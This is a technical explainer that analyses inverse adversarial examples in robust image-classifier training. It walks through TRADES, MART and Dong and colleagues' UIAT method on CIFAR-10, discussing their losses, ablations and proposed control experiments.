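# Inverse adversaries in adversarial training: how they are built and whether they improve robustness

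## Adversarial training and the problem inverse adversaries address

An inverse adversary is an image with small pixel changes that make a classifier more confident in the correct label. An adversarial example has equally small changes that make the classifier less confident in that label and often cause it to choose a wrong one. Some methods for training robust image classifiers teach the network to match its output on an adversarial example to its output on the inverse adversary of the same image. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* to fix what they saw as a flaw in earlier robust training.

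### Attacks and how to measure them

A classifier takes an image $x$ and returns a list of probabilities $p(x)$, one for each class. The probability of the correct label $y$ is $p_y(x)$. The cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, is zero when the network puts all its probability on the correct label, about 0.1 when it puts 90% there, and about 2.3 when it puts 10% there. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss over the training set.

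An attacker changes the image but not the model's weights. Usually, all pixel values may change at once, but none by more than a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ for a change $\delta$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, most papers use a radius of 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale in which image files store brightness. People rarely notice a change of that size.

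The standard way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel must change to raise the loss $L$. Using only its sign moves every pixel up or down by the full step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the natural image, the unmodified image from the dataset. Dong and colleagues take ten such steps of 2/255 during training and twenty during testing.

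PGD is a search that can fail, so a network that withstands it may be robust or may just have gradients that are useless to the attacker. The second case was common in the early literature. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five published CIFAR-10 defences whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under better attacks. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, guards against this. It is a fixed set of four attacks, three that use the network's gradients and one that uses only its outputs, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. In the tests of Dong and colleagues, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image classifier) with standard adversarial training keeps 51.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 47.68% under AutoAttack.

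### Adversarial training, TRADES and MART

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{CE}\big(p(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately against the current weights. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. Because each update changes the weights, the attack has to run again on every batch.

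This objective contains no term for the natural image. Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts. One is the natural error, from images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The other is the boundary error, from images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so that a small push carries them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

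$$L_{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \omega \cdot \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term trains the network to predict the label of the natural image. The second pulls the output on the attacked image towards the output on the natural one, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $\omega$ controls the trade-off between robustness and natural accuracy. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, raising $\omega$ from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61% but reduced natural accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%.

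Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, kept the KL term and changed its weight from image to image. Their method is MART, for misclassification aware adversarial training. With $\hat{x}$ for the adversarial example, which here comes from PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the objective is

$$L_{BCE}\big(p(\hat{x}), y\big) + \omega \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\hat{x})\big) \cdot \big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

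$L_{BCE}$ is a "boosted" cross-entropy that adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is close to 0 when the network confidently classifies the natural image correctly, and close to 1 when it gives the correct label almost no probability. MART therefore applies the KL term mostly to images that the network gets wrong.

### When the target is wrong

Both methods use the network's output on the natural image as the alignment target, which is the set of probabilities that its output on the attacked image has to match. The KL term does not use the correct label. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. However, it also means that the term pushes the network to match the target whether the target is good or bad.

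If a network gives a picture of a cat 30% for "cat" and 60% for "dog", the KL term is lowest when the attacked version gets the same probabilities. The TRADES attack searches for the image whose output differs most from the natural output, which here is mostly "dog". It may therefore find an image that the network correctly classifies as a cat, and the KL term will then pull that output back towards "dog". The cross-entropy term counters this by correcting the natural output over time, but some errors remain. A small network that Wang and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training still misclassified 13% of its own training images. *A3T* (2022), a paper on adversarial training that takes natural accuracy into account, interprets MART similarly, saying that the space around a misclassified image fills up with samples of both the true class and the wrong one.

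Dong and colleagues set out to fix this flaw. They claim that matching one misclassified image to another "might have an unnecessary or even harmful effect" on robustness. To support this, they ranked test images by cross-entropy loss, split the ranking in half, and plotted each half's accuracy as the attack grew stronger. A network without adversarial training collapsed under even a small perturbation. In an adversarially trained network, the high-loss half lost more accuracy than the low-loss half. A second plot of the same kind shows that a TRADES model's accuracy on the two halves differed by 73.6 percentage points at a radius of 8/255. The model can therefore have classified at most 26.4% of the high-loss images correctly under attack, and must have classified at least 73.6% of the low-loss ones correctly. A variant of Dong and colleagues' method that needs less computation narrowed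 the gap to 69.4 points.

The plots show that hard images are easier to attack, which is expected because a high loss means that the network already gives the correct label little probability. They don't show the effect of the training loss, because they don't compare a network that aligns its misclassified images with one that doesn't. The plots also mainly concern images that the network classifies correctly. An attack can't reduce accuracy on images that are already misclassified, so the steeper fall in the high-loss half must come from images that were classified correctly before the attack, if only narrowly. The paper's adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifies 83.80% of natural CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and with such a network at least two thirds of the high-loss half would be correct before any attack.

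An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues comes much closer to a test of the harm claim, and it points the other way. They took the 13% of training images that their eight-layer network misclassified and an equally large set that it got right, then retrained the network several times and treated one of the two sets differently each time:

- With the misclassified images left unattacked during training, robust accuracy on the test set dropped sharply. The same change to the correctly classified set cost little.
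- With a weak single-step attack on the misclassified images in place of ten-step PGD, robust accuracy barely moved.
- With a KL term added on the misclassified images, pulling attacked outputs towards natural ones, robust accuracy rose significantly. The same term on the correctly classified set also helped, though less.

The last result is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' suspicion that this alignment damages robustness. The alignment improved robustness, and improved it most on the images where the target is wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed the KL term from the full MART objective on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell, and the drop was largest late in training.

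All of these comparisons measure robustness with 20-step PGD, and MART looks better under PGD than under stronger attacks. In the CIFAR-10 results of Dong and colleagues, MART has higher robust accuracy than TRADES under PGD (53.94% vs. 52.21%) but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack (48.04% vs. 48.88%). That comparison is between two whole objectives, so it cannot isolate the effect of the KL term, but it makes a gain measured only with PGD less convincing.

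Still, the cat example suggests why a wrong target might help. Suppose the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 30% to 10%. Matching the natural output then raises it back to 30%, which is still the wrong answer but a better one than the network gives under attack. The KL term starts to hinder learning only once the network does better on the attacked image than on the natural one. On this view, a misclassified natural image is a poor target because it limits how much the network can improve, but "harmful" is too strong a word for most of its effect. There is still a weaker case for replacing it, as long as a better target can be found with a reasonable amount of computation.

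### The inverse adversary

The replacement that Dong and colleagues propose comes from running the attack backwards. An adversarial example maximizes the loss within a radius $\varepsilon$. An inverse adversary $\check{x}$ minimizes it, within a radius $\varepsilon'$ of its own:

$$\check{x} = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon'} L_{CE}\big(p(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

PGD can solve this too if the sign of its step is reversed. If a few such steps raise the probability of "cat" for the cat picture from 30% to 70%, the network now has an output worth copying. The steps lower the loss, but a badly misclassified image may reach the edge of the allowed radius before the correct label becomes the most likely.

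Around any natural image, the adversarial direction is the one in which the loss rises fastest and the model is least robust. An inverse adversary is made by moving the image the opposite way, into a region where the network already performs well. Dong and colleagues still generate adversarial examples with PGD and train on them with the correct label. They use the inverse adversary only in the KL term, where the network's output on it replaces the output on the natural image. Using inverse adversaries as the training inputs would give the network easy images and would not prepare it for an attack.

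Making an inverse adversary also requires the correct label, since the label is part of the loss. The technique can therefore supply targets during training, when labels are available, but it cannot clean up test images, which come without them.

Dong and colleagues trace the idea to *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), in which Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make physical objects easier for existing vision systems to recognize. They designed stickers and surface textures, such as the markings on a drone's landing pad, to minimize a trained classifier's loss, and found that a patch one-twentieth the size of an ImageNet photograph raised accuracy by 26.3%. Their method changes the object and leaves the classifier fixed, whereas inverse adversarial training uses the same minimization to change the classifier.

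*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes friendly adversarial training, a different method with a similar-looking formula. Its training images also minimize the loss, but only among images that the network misclassifies by at least a set margin. In practice, PGD increases the loss as usual and stops when the network first misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. If the network never misclassifies it, PGD runs to the end. Stopping early is meant to avoid training on attacked images that lie deep inside another class, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues blame for the loss of natural accuracy. The resulting attack is weaker but still serves as a training input, whereas an inverse adversary is built by decreasing the loss from the first step.

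## Building an inverse adversary

Dong and colleagues write the PGD update with its sign reversed as

$$\check{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon'}\big(\check{x}^t - \alpha' \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\check{x}^t} L_{Inv}(\check{x}^t, y))\big)$$

The projection is the same as in the attack, except that it uses the inverse adversary's own radius $\varepsilon'$. The loss $L_{Inv}$ is the cross-entropy plus a term that compares the network's internal features. Cross-entropy alone would also work, and the paper uses it when the fastest training is needed.

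### One image at a time

*Supplementary Material for "The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend"*, by Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, sets the inverse radius $\varepsilon'$ to 4/255, half the attack's 8/255. The search for the inverse adversary takes five steps of 2/255, while the attack on CIFAR-10 takes ten steps of the same size. The search starts from the natural image plus random noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter of one brightness level.

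A pixel needs only two steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the radius. The other three steps matter for pixels whose gradient changes sign on the way, since these can turn back. The attack's ten steps could carry a pixel 20/255, which is two and a half times its radius, and the five inverse steps could also carry a pixel two and a half times theirs. The inverse search takes half as many steps as the attack within half the radius, so it is just as thorough relative to its radius.

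The network's weights stay fixed during the search. Once the weights change, the old inverse adversary is out of date, so the method builds a new one for every image in every batch. This can reportedly take almost as long as making the adversarial example.

### The feature term

The full inverse loss is

$$L_{Inv}(\check{x}, y) = L_{CE}\big(p(\check{x}), y\big) + \beta \Big[ \|F(\check{x}) - F(x)\|_1 - \|F(\check{x}) - F(\hat{x})\|_1 \Big]$$

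$F(x)$ is the features of $x$, the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute differences between two such lists. The weight $\beta$ is 1. Minimizing this loss reduces the distance to the natural image's features and increases the distance to the adversarial example's. The attack has to run first because the formula contains the adversarial example $\hat{x}$.

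Dong and colleagues justify the term geometrically. They argue that the region where a network is confident of a class should be far from any decision boundary, and therefore far from adversarial examples. Ideally, natural images should lie in that region too. They add that the term keeps inverse adversaries from overfitting to "extremely high predictions". An extreme prediction would make a poor alignment target. If the target puts all its probability on the correct label, the KL divergence reduces to $-\log p_y(\hat{x})$, the cross-entropy already in the training loss. The inverse adversary would then only put more weight on the label.

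It is less clear that the formula prevents this. Take one feature and call its value $n$ in the natural image, $v$ in the adversarial example and $a$ in the inverse adversary. Suppose the attack raised it, so that $n < v$. Its contribution to the bracket is

$$|a-n| - |a-v| = \begin{cases} n - v & \text{if } a \le n \\ 2a - n - v & \text{if } n < a < v \\ v - n & \text{if } a \ge v \end{cases}$$

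This term has a slope only between $n$ and $v$. Below $n$, the two distances grow at the same rate and cancel, so nothing pulls the feature back towards its natural value. The term therefore resists moving a feature in the direction the attack moved it, but allows changes of any size in the opposite direction. Steps that lower the loss will often move features in that opposite direction, where the term does not limit confidence.

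This may be an advantage. When the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the natural image's features are roughly those of a dog, and a term that actually kept the inverse adversary's features close to them would hinder the correction.

Dong and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 2 before choosing 1, and in their ablation the term added less than one percentage point of accuracy under AutoAttack. Both published tests measure the trained model's accuracy, not the confidence of the inverse adversaries, so the small gain could have a different cause from the one Dong and colleagues give.

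### One perturbation per class

To save time, Dong and colleagues replace the separate search for each image with one perturbation $z_c$ for each class $c$. All images of horses share one pattern of pixel changes, and all images of ships share another. They also hope that a shared pattern will average out the peculiarities of individual images. The method, Universal Inverse Adversarial Training (UIAT), builds on earlier work on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that cause a network to misclassify a large share of all images.

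They require only that $z_c$ lower the inverse loss for "most" images of its class, without fixing a proportion. For the $N_c$ images of class $c$ in a batch, the problem to solve is

$$\min_{\|z_c\|_\infty < \varepsilon} \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i=1}^{N_c} L_{Inv}(x_i + z_c,\, c)$$

The algorithm takes one gradient step towards a solution in each batch and carries the result over to the next. In order, its lines do the following:

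1. Give the network random weights, and fill $z_c$ for every class with the same faint noise that starts the single-image search.
2. Take a batch of 128 images and set a running loss $l_c$ to zero for every class.
3. For each image $x_j$ in the batch, run the ordinary PGD attack to get the adversarial example $\hat{x}_j$.
4. Add the current perturbation of the image's own class, which gives the inverse adversary $\check{x}_j = x_j + z_{y_j}$.
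5. Compute $L_{Inv}$ for $\check{x}_j$ and add it to the running loss of that class.
6. After the last image, update every class once: $z_c \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon'}\big(z_c - \alpha' \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{z_c} l_c)\big)$, with a step $\alpha'$ of 4/255.
7. Form the alignment target for each image from the network's output on $\check{x}_j$.
8. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on $\hat{x}_j$ plus the KL divergence from the target.
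9. Go on to the next batch with the new weights and the new perturbations.

The equation averages the loss over the images of a class, but the algorithm sums it. Both give the same update, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient.

The mismatch in the bound is more serious. The equation limits $z_c$ to $\varepsilon$, the attack's radius (8/255 in the published settings), while the algorithm limits it to $\varepsilon'$ (4/255). Dong and colleagues' preprint has the same discrepancy. The $\varepsilon$ in the equation is almost certainly a mistake, since the paper's definition of a universal inverse perturbation also projects to $\varepsilon'$ and the experimental settings give 4/255 as the inverse radius. Reimplementations should therefore follow the algorithm.

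As printed, the algorithm also builds $\check{x}_j$ before it updates $z_c$ and doesn't rebuild it afterwards, so each target comes from the previous batch's perturbation. In the first batch, the inverse adversary is the natural image with a trace of noise. This lag hardly matters over a full run, because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make about 391 batches per epoch (one pass through the training set), or about 39,000 updates in 100 epochs.

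The step size has a larger effect on what the perturbation can become. A step of 4/255 equals the radius, so once the initial noise is gone, each pixel of $z_c$ can only be at $-4/255$, 0 or $+4/255$. Two successive updates in the same direction take a pixel to the edge of this range from any starting value. Although the method keeps $z_c$ throughout training, a few batches can therefore erase the effect of earlier ones. A pixel stays at the edge only if successive batches keep pushing it in the same direction, and the other pixels keep changing.

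A batch represents each class better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 128 holds about 13 images per class, enough for some averaging. On CIFAR-100, it holds 1.28 per class on average, and more than a quarter of the classes have none. A class without images has a zero gradient and keeps its old perturbation. For the other classes, each step fits one or two images, so the "universal" perturbation is closer to a single-image perturbation shaped by the last few images of that class.

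Other things being equal, the images in a batch that the network finds hard affect the shared perturbation most. This is because the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of the correct class is $p_y - 1$, which is near zero when the network is already confident in that class. This weighting suits the method's purpose, since the hard images are the ones whose natural outputs make the worst targets.

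### How much confidence the perturbations add

Dong and colleagues show three example images with the network's confidence in the correct class. The last two columns here express the change as odds, $p_y/(1-p_y)$, because a confidence that starts near 100% can rise only slightly.

| Image | Natural | Single-image | Class-universal | Odds multiplied by (single-image) | Odds multiplied by (class-universal) |
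|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 66.23% | 74.91% | 68.59% | 1.52 | 1.11 |
| Horse | 90.96% | 97.70% | 96.18% | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Ship | 88.09% | 94.05% | 93.20% | 2.14 | 1.85 |

The shared perturbation has part of the single-image search's effect on all three images. It adds 5.11 percentage points for the ship, compared with 5.96 from the search, and 5.22 for the horse, compared with 6.74. For the airplane it adds only 2.36 points, compared with 8.68. The paper's conclusion from these examples, that the shared perturbation has a similar effect to the individual one, is fair for the horse and the ship but generous for the airplane.

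Sharing one pattern across images would likely weaken its effect, because a pattern tied to pixel positions cannot follow an object that is on the left in one picture and on the right in the next. The effect weakens most for the airplane, which has the lowest starting confidence, but three pictures are far too few to establish that sharing is worst for uncertain images.

A bigger limitation is that the examples include no natural images that the network misclassifies, and the argument for inverse adversaries depends on such images. The network classifies all three natural images correctly, with at least 66% confidence in the right label.

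### Why a misclassified image can stay misclassified

Whether five small steps can correct a wrong answer depends on how wrong it is and how strongly the network reacts to its input. Let $m = \log p_k(x) - \log p_y(x)$ be the lead of the wrong class $k$ over the correct class $y$. For small changes, a perturbation within $\varepsilon'$ can reduce this lead by at most about

$$\varepsilon' \cdot \|\nabla_x m\|_1$$

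where the norm adds up the absolute gradients of all pixels. If the lead is larger than this, the wrong class stays ahead.

The network gave the earlier cat picture 30% for "cat" and 60% for "dog", so the odds of "cat" against "dog" would have to double for the two to be equally likely. Assume that the other classes lose probability in proportion. If the picture responded like the airplane, the inverse adversary would have 39% for "cat" and 52% for "dog", and the network would still call it a dog. If it responded like the ship, "cat" would narrowly win, 48% to 45%. A rise from 30% to 70% would multiply the odds of "cat" by 5.4, more than in any of the published examples. If the network started from 5% for "cat" and 90% for "dog", the odds would have to grow eighteenfold for "cat" to match "dog".

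Adversarial training makes this worse. It trains the network to change its output little when the pixels change little, which keeps the gradient in the bound above small. That limits helpful perturbations as well as harmful ones, though not necessarily equally. Dong and colleagues observe that inverse adversaries of their finished model are "prone to be classified correctly", and they describe the model as easily affected by inverse perturbations yet less susceptible to attacks than TRADES. But that model had already been trained for many epochs to match its outputs to inverse adversaries. Their observations are weaker evidence about the early epochs, when the network makes more mistakes and good targets would be most useful.

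The construction does not guarantee a correct target, but it usually gives a better one than the natural image does. A target of 39% for "cat" is still wrong, but it trains the network toward a higher probability for the correct class than a target of 30% would. A radius of 4/255 is least likely to correct the worst errors, where the network is confident and wrong.

### Choosing the radius, the steps and the sharing

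A larger radius would correct more of these images, but it has drawbacks. The attack and the inverse search tend to push a pixel in opposite directions, so the adversarial example and the inverse adversary can differ by up to $\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$, or 12/255, at any pixel. TRADES and MART align two images that are at most 8/255 apart. Doubling $\varepsilon'$ to match the attack would raise the maximum difference to 16/255 and require the network to give matching outputs across that whole distance. A larger radius also leaves more room for the extreme confidence that the method is meant to avoid, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found that increasing the radius makes overfitting worse.

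Dong and colleagues' sensitivity tests vary $\beta$ and several training settings but not the radius. Later work has mostly inherited their choice. Zhang, Weng and colleagues keep the inverse loss and the radius of 4/255, with steps of 2/255. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, also generate their inverse adversaries with the UIAT settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both papers do so to make their comparisons with UIAT fair, so the long life of these settings is not evidence that they are the best ones. (Both also write the inverse adversary as $x - \delta$ instead of $x + \delta$. This changes nothing, because the negative of every allowed perturbation is also allowed.)

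Two steps of 2/255 already reach the edge of the 4/255 radius, so extra steps help only to the extent that the gradient changes direction within it. An adversarially trained network should be fairly smooth that close to an image, so the extra steps should matter little. The shared version uses a single step per batch because it starts from the previous batch's pattern.

The choice between single-image and shared perturbations is mainly a trade-off between strength and training time. The single-image search fits each image separately and raises confidence more in all three published examples. The shared version trains faster, but in the UIAT ablation it raised natural accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy until other components were added. Work on a related problem suggests that fitting each image has some benefit. Luo and colleagues correct the alignment target for the influence of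 the image's background, and they compared setting the correction strength for each image with averaging it over each class. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the per-image version reached 54.56% and the per-class version 53.73%, because images of the same class differ in how much their backgrounds help or mislead. Their experiment varies the correction and not the perturbation, so it does not show how much UIAT loses by sharing perturbations.

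## Using the inverse adversary as a training target

UIAT trains the network on adversarial examples and uses the inverse adversary only to supply the alignment target. Dong and colleagues define its loss as

$$L_{UIAT} = L_{CE}\big(p(\hat{x}), y\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(t)} \,\|\, p(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term is the loss of standard adversarial training. In the second term, $p^{(t)}$ is the alignment target in epoch $t$. For roughly the first three quarters of training, the target is the network's current output on the inverse adversary, $p(\check{x})$. The weight $\lambda$ is 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 3.0 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

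Neither term of the UIAT loss includes the natural image, so the network has to learn to classify natural images from slightly changed copies of them. TRADES, by contrast, trains the network directly on natural images and their labels.

### What the two terms add up to

For a fixed target, the two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy loss with a blended label. If $y$ stands for the list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, the blend is

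$$s = \frac{y + \lambda\, p^{(t)}}{1 + \lambda}$$

and the UIAT loss equals $1+\lambda$ times the cross-entropy against $s$, plus a constant. With $\lambda = 3.5$, the true label makes up 22% of the blend and the target 78%. On SVHN the shares are 25% and 75%.

The blend helps explain why a target that is still wrong can be useful. The natural output on the earlier cat picture was 30% "cat" and 60% "dog". Blended with the true label at $\lambda = 3.5$, it becomes 45.6% "cat" and 46.7% "dog", so the network would still be learning to call the attacked picture a dog, though barely. If the inverse adversary raises "cat" only to 39% and leaves "dog" at 52%, its output still favors "dog", but the blend is 52.6% "cat" and 40.4% "dog", so the network learns to call the picture a cat.

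The blend also limits how confident the network should become. Cross-entropy on the true label alone keeps falling as the network's confidence in that label rises to 100%. With a fixed target of 60% for the correct class, the UIAT loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 69% on the adversarial example, and it rises if the network becomes more confident.

The effect of the KL term also depends on the attack. UIAT's attack maximizes the cross-entropy. If both this attack and the search for the inverse adversary succeed, the KL term raises the probability of the correct label on the adversarial example, even if the target's top label is wrong. TRADES doesn't guarantee this, because its attack may turn a misclassified image into a correctly classified one.

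Dong and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 1 to 8 in the one-off version of the method, which requires less computation. Higher values increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack and reduced natural accuracy. As $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 8, the true label's share of the blend falls from one half to one ninth, and training puts more weight on matching the model's outputs for two versions of an image. The weight in TRADES has a similar effect, although TRADES computes its label loss on natural images.

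### Averaging the target over epochs

A network's output on a given image fluctuates from one epoch to the next, which makes it a noisy target. UIAT therefore switches to a running average late in training:

$$p^{(t)} = \begin{cases} p(\check{x}) & \text{if } t < T \\ \gamma\, p^{(t-1)} + (1-\gamma)\, p(\check{x}) & \text{if } t \ge T \end{cases}$$

Dong and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 and start averaging at epoch $T = 75$ of 100, or at epoch 350 of 400 in their longer runs with synthetic training images. They start late because the network's features are unstable early in training. In their tests, robust accuracy rose with $\gamma$ up to 0.9, and starting in the second half of training worked better than starting earlier.

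With these settings, the target changes so slowly that for several epochs after the switch, the network is mainly trained to match its own output from epoch 74. In epoch 75, that output makes up 90% of the target and the current output makes up the other 10%. The share from epoch 74 falls to 53% in epoch 80, 19% in epoch 90 and 6.5% in epoch 100. No other epoch ever contributes more than 10%.

The average needs one stored list of probabilities per training image. That comes to 500,000 numbers on CIFAR-10 and 5 million on CIFAR-100, which fit easily in memory. An implementation has to index the lists by image, because shuffling changes each image's position in the batch. If it also crops or flips the images at random in each epoch, as is usual on CIFAR-10, the stored probabilities will come from a different version of the image than the one the network is training on.

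Averaging is the most valuable component in the published ablation. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with class-universal perturbations:

| Feature term | Averaging | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 85.19% | 47.63% |
| No | Yes | 84.85% | 48.83% |
| Yes | No | 85.11% | 48.47% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.01% | 49.11% |

Averaging adds 1.20 points of robust accuracy without the feature term and 0.64 points with it, but slightly lowers natural accuracy. The table doesn't give the spread between repeated runs, but Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) measured it for two other defences in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They trained each defence five times, also with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation under AutoAttack was just under half a point for both. A gain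 of 1.20 points is therefore probably real, while 0.64 points could easily be noise.

Without averaging, UIAT scores 48.47%, slightly below the 48.88% that Dong and colleagues report for TRADES. Averaging does not require inverse adversaries, since one could also average the network's outputs on natural images, but the ablation does not test this. Some of UIAT's advantage over TRADES may therefore come from averaging, which makes the targets steadier, rather than from the inverse adversaries.

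### Computing the targets only once

The one-off version goes further and computes inverse targets in a single epoch $T'$, which is epoch 80 of 100 (or 320 of 400). It has three stages:

1. Before epoch 80, the target is the network's current output on the natural image.
2. In epoch 80, the method makes inverse adversaries and uses the network's outputs on them as targets.
3. From epoch 81 to the end, it reuses the probabilities from epoch 80 without recomputing them.

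This version has no running average. Its motivation is that the network's features change little late in training, so an inverse target from epoch 80 should still be good in epoch 100. When discussing the results, Dong and colleagues describe this version as freezing the class perturbations, but their formula freezes the output probabilities. The difference matters to anyone who reimplements it, because with frozen perturbations the network would still have to process the inverse adversaries in every later epoch, and the targets would change along with its weights.

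The one-off version reaches almost the same accuracy as full UIAT on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (49.05% vs. 49.11%). This complicates the original argument, because for 79 of its 100 epochs the one-off version aligns adversarial examples with natural images, including misclassified ones, a practice that Dong and colleagues suspect harms robustness. If it does, 21 epochs with a different target are enough to undo the harm.

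Those last epochs also change two things at once, since the targets now come from inverse adversaries and are frozen. A control run could separate the two effects by training a network the same way but using its outputs on natural images, frozen at epoch 80, as the targets. If that network did equally well, the benefit would come from freezing. No published ablation includes this run.

The timing of the switch makes a noticeable difference. Dong and colleagues tried values of $T'$ from 40 to 90 and report a "huge performance variance", with better results in the second half of training. The differences are small in absolute terms, since the axes of their plot run only from 48% to 50% for robust accuracy and from 82% to 86% for natural accuracy. But two points of robust accuracy is more than the gap between UIAT and standard adversarial training in the same paper. If they chose epoch 80 from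 this plot, the headline figure for the one-off version is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of several tries.

The method is probably sensitive to $T'$ because a frozen target keeps the errors of the network that produced it. The network misclassifies more images in epoch 40 than in epoch 80, and freezing the targets at epoch 40 would repeat those mistakes for the rest of training. Freezing very late leaves few epochs in which to use the new targets. $T'$ will probably have to be tuned again for each new dataset, which uses some of the computation that the one-off version saves.

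### Is an inverse target just a stronger pull?

An invented example helps show what changes when an inverse target replaces a natural one. A model with two classes takes an input of two numbers, $(a, b)$. Its logit for the correct class is $2a - b$, and the probability of that class is $1/(1+e^{-(2a-b)})$. The attack may change each number by up to 0.1, and the inverse search may change each by up to 0.05, the same two-to-one ratio as in UIAT.

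The input $(-0.1, 0.1)$ has a logit of $-0.3$ and a probability of 0.426, so the model misclassifies it. The attack lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by 0.1 each, which takes the logit to $-0.6$ and the probability to 0.354. The inverse search moves both numbers the other way by 0.05. This raises the logit to $-0.15$ and the probability to 0.463, but the model still misclassifies the inverse adversary.

With two classes and a fixed target, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the adversarial logit has a simple form. Its size is the difference between the target probability and the adversarial probability. The table gives this difference, here called the pull, for the misclassified input and for a correctly classified one. (The pulls come from unrounded probabilities.)

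| | Input (−0.1, 0.1) | Input (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 0.426 | 0.599 |
| Adversarial probability | 0.354 | 0.525 |
| Inverse probability | 0.463 | 0.634 |
| Pull with natural target | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Pull with inverse target | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| Ratio of the two pulls | 1.52 | 1.48 |

The argument for inverse adversaries was that misclassified images need better targets. In this model, however, the inverse target pulls about 1.5 times as hard on both the misclassified input and the correctly classified one.

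The factor of 1.5 comes from the two radii. In a linear model, the attack lowers the logit in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the inverse search raises it in proportion to $\varepsilon'$. The distance from the adversarial logit to the target therefore grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$, a factor of $1 + \varepsilon'/\varepsilon$. With UIAT's radii of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\varepsilon' = 4/255$, this factor is 1.5. A real network is not linear, and class-universal perturbations are weaker, so the factor will vary from image to image.

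Keeping the natural target and raising $\lambda$ from 3.5 to 5.25 would give nearly the same pull. Training would start in almost the same way, but the blended labels differ. For the misclassified input, the blended label with a natural target gives the correct class 0.553 at $\lambda = 3.5$ but only 0.517 at $\lambda = 5.25$, because the true label has a smaller share. Keeping $\lambda$ at 3.5 and switching to the inverse target raises it to 0.582. If inverse adversaries have an advantage of their own, it may be that they strengthen the alignment without reducing the true label's share.

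This suggests a control experiment that trains networks with UIAT's loss, attack and averaging, but uses the output on the natural image as the target and varies $\lambda$ over a range that includes 5.25. Plotting robust accuracy against natural accuracy would give one curve, and repeating the runs with inverse targets would give another. If the inverse-target curve is higher, inverse adversaries provide a benefit that a larger $\lambda$ cannot. If the curves coincide, inverse adversaries have the same effect as changing $\lambda$ but require more computation.

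The published comparisons with TRADES and MART cannot isolate the effect of the target, because both methods also differ from UIAT in other ways. The sweep over $\lambda$ in Dong and colleagues covers only the one-off version of UIAT. An experiment that isolates the target would be easy to set up, since the first stage of that version already trains with UIAT's loss and natural targets.

### Gradients through the target

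The discussion so far has treated the target as fixed, but the network being trained also produces the target. A weight update can therefore reduce the KL divergence by moving the output on the adversarial example towards the target or by moving the target towards that output. Moving the target towards that output makes the network worse on the easier image. A stop-gradient can prevent this by treating the target as a constant during the update.

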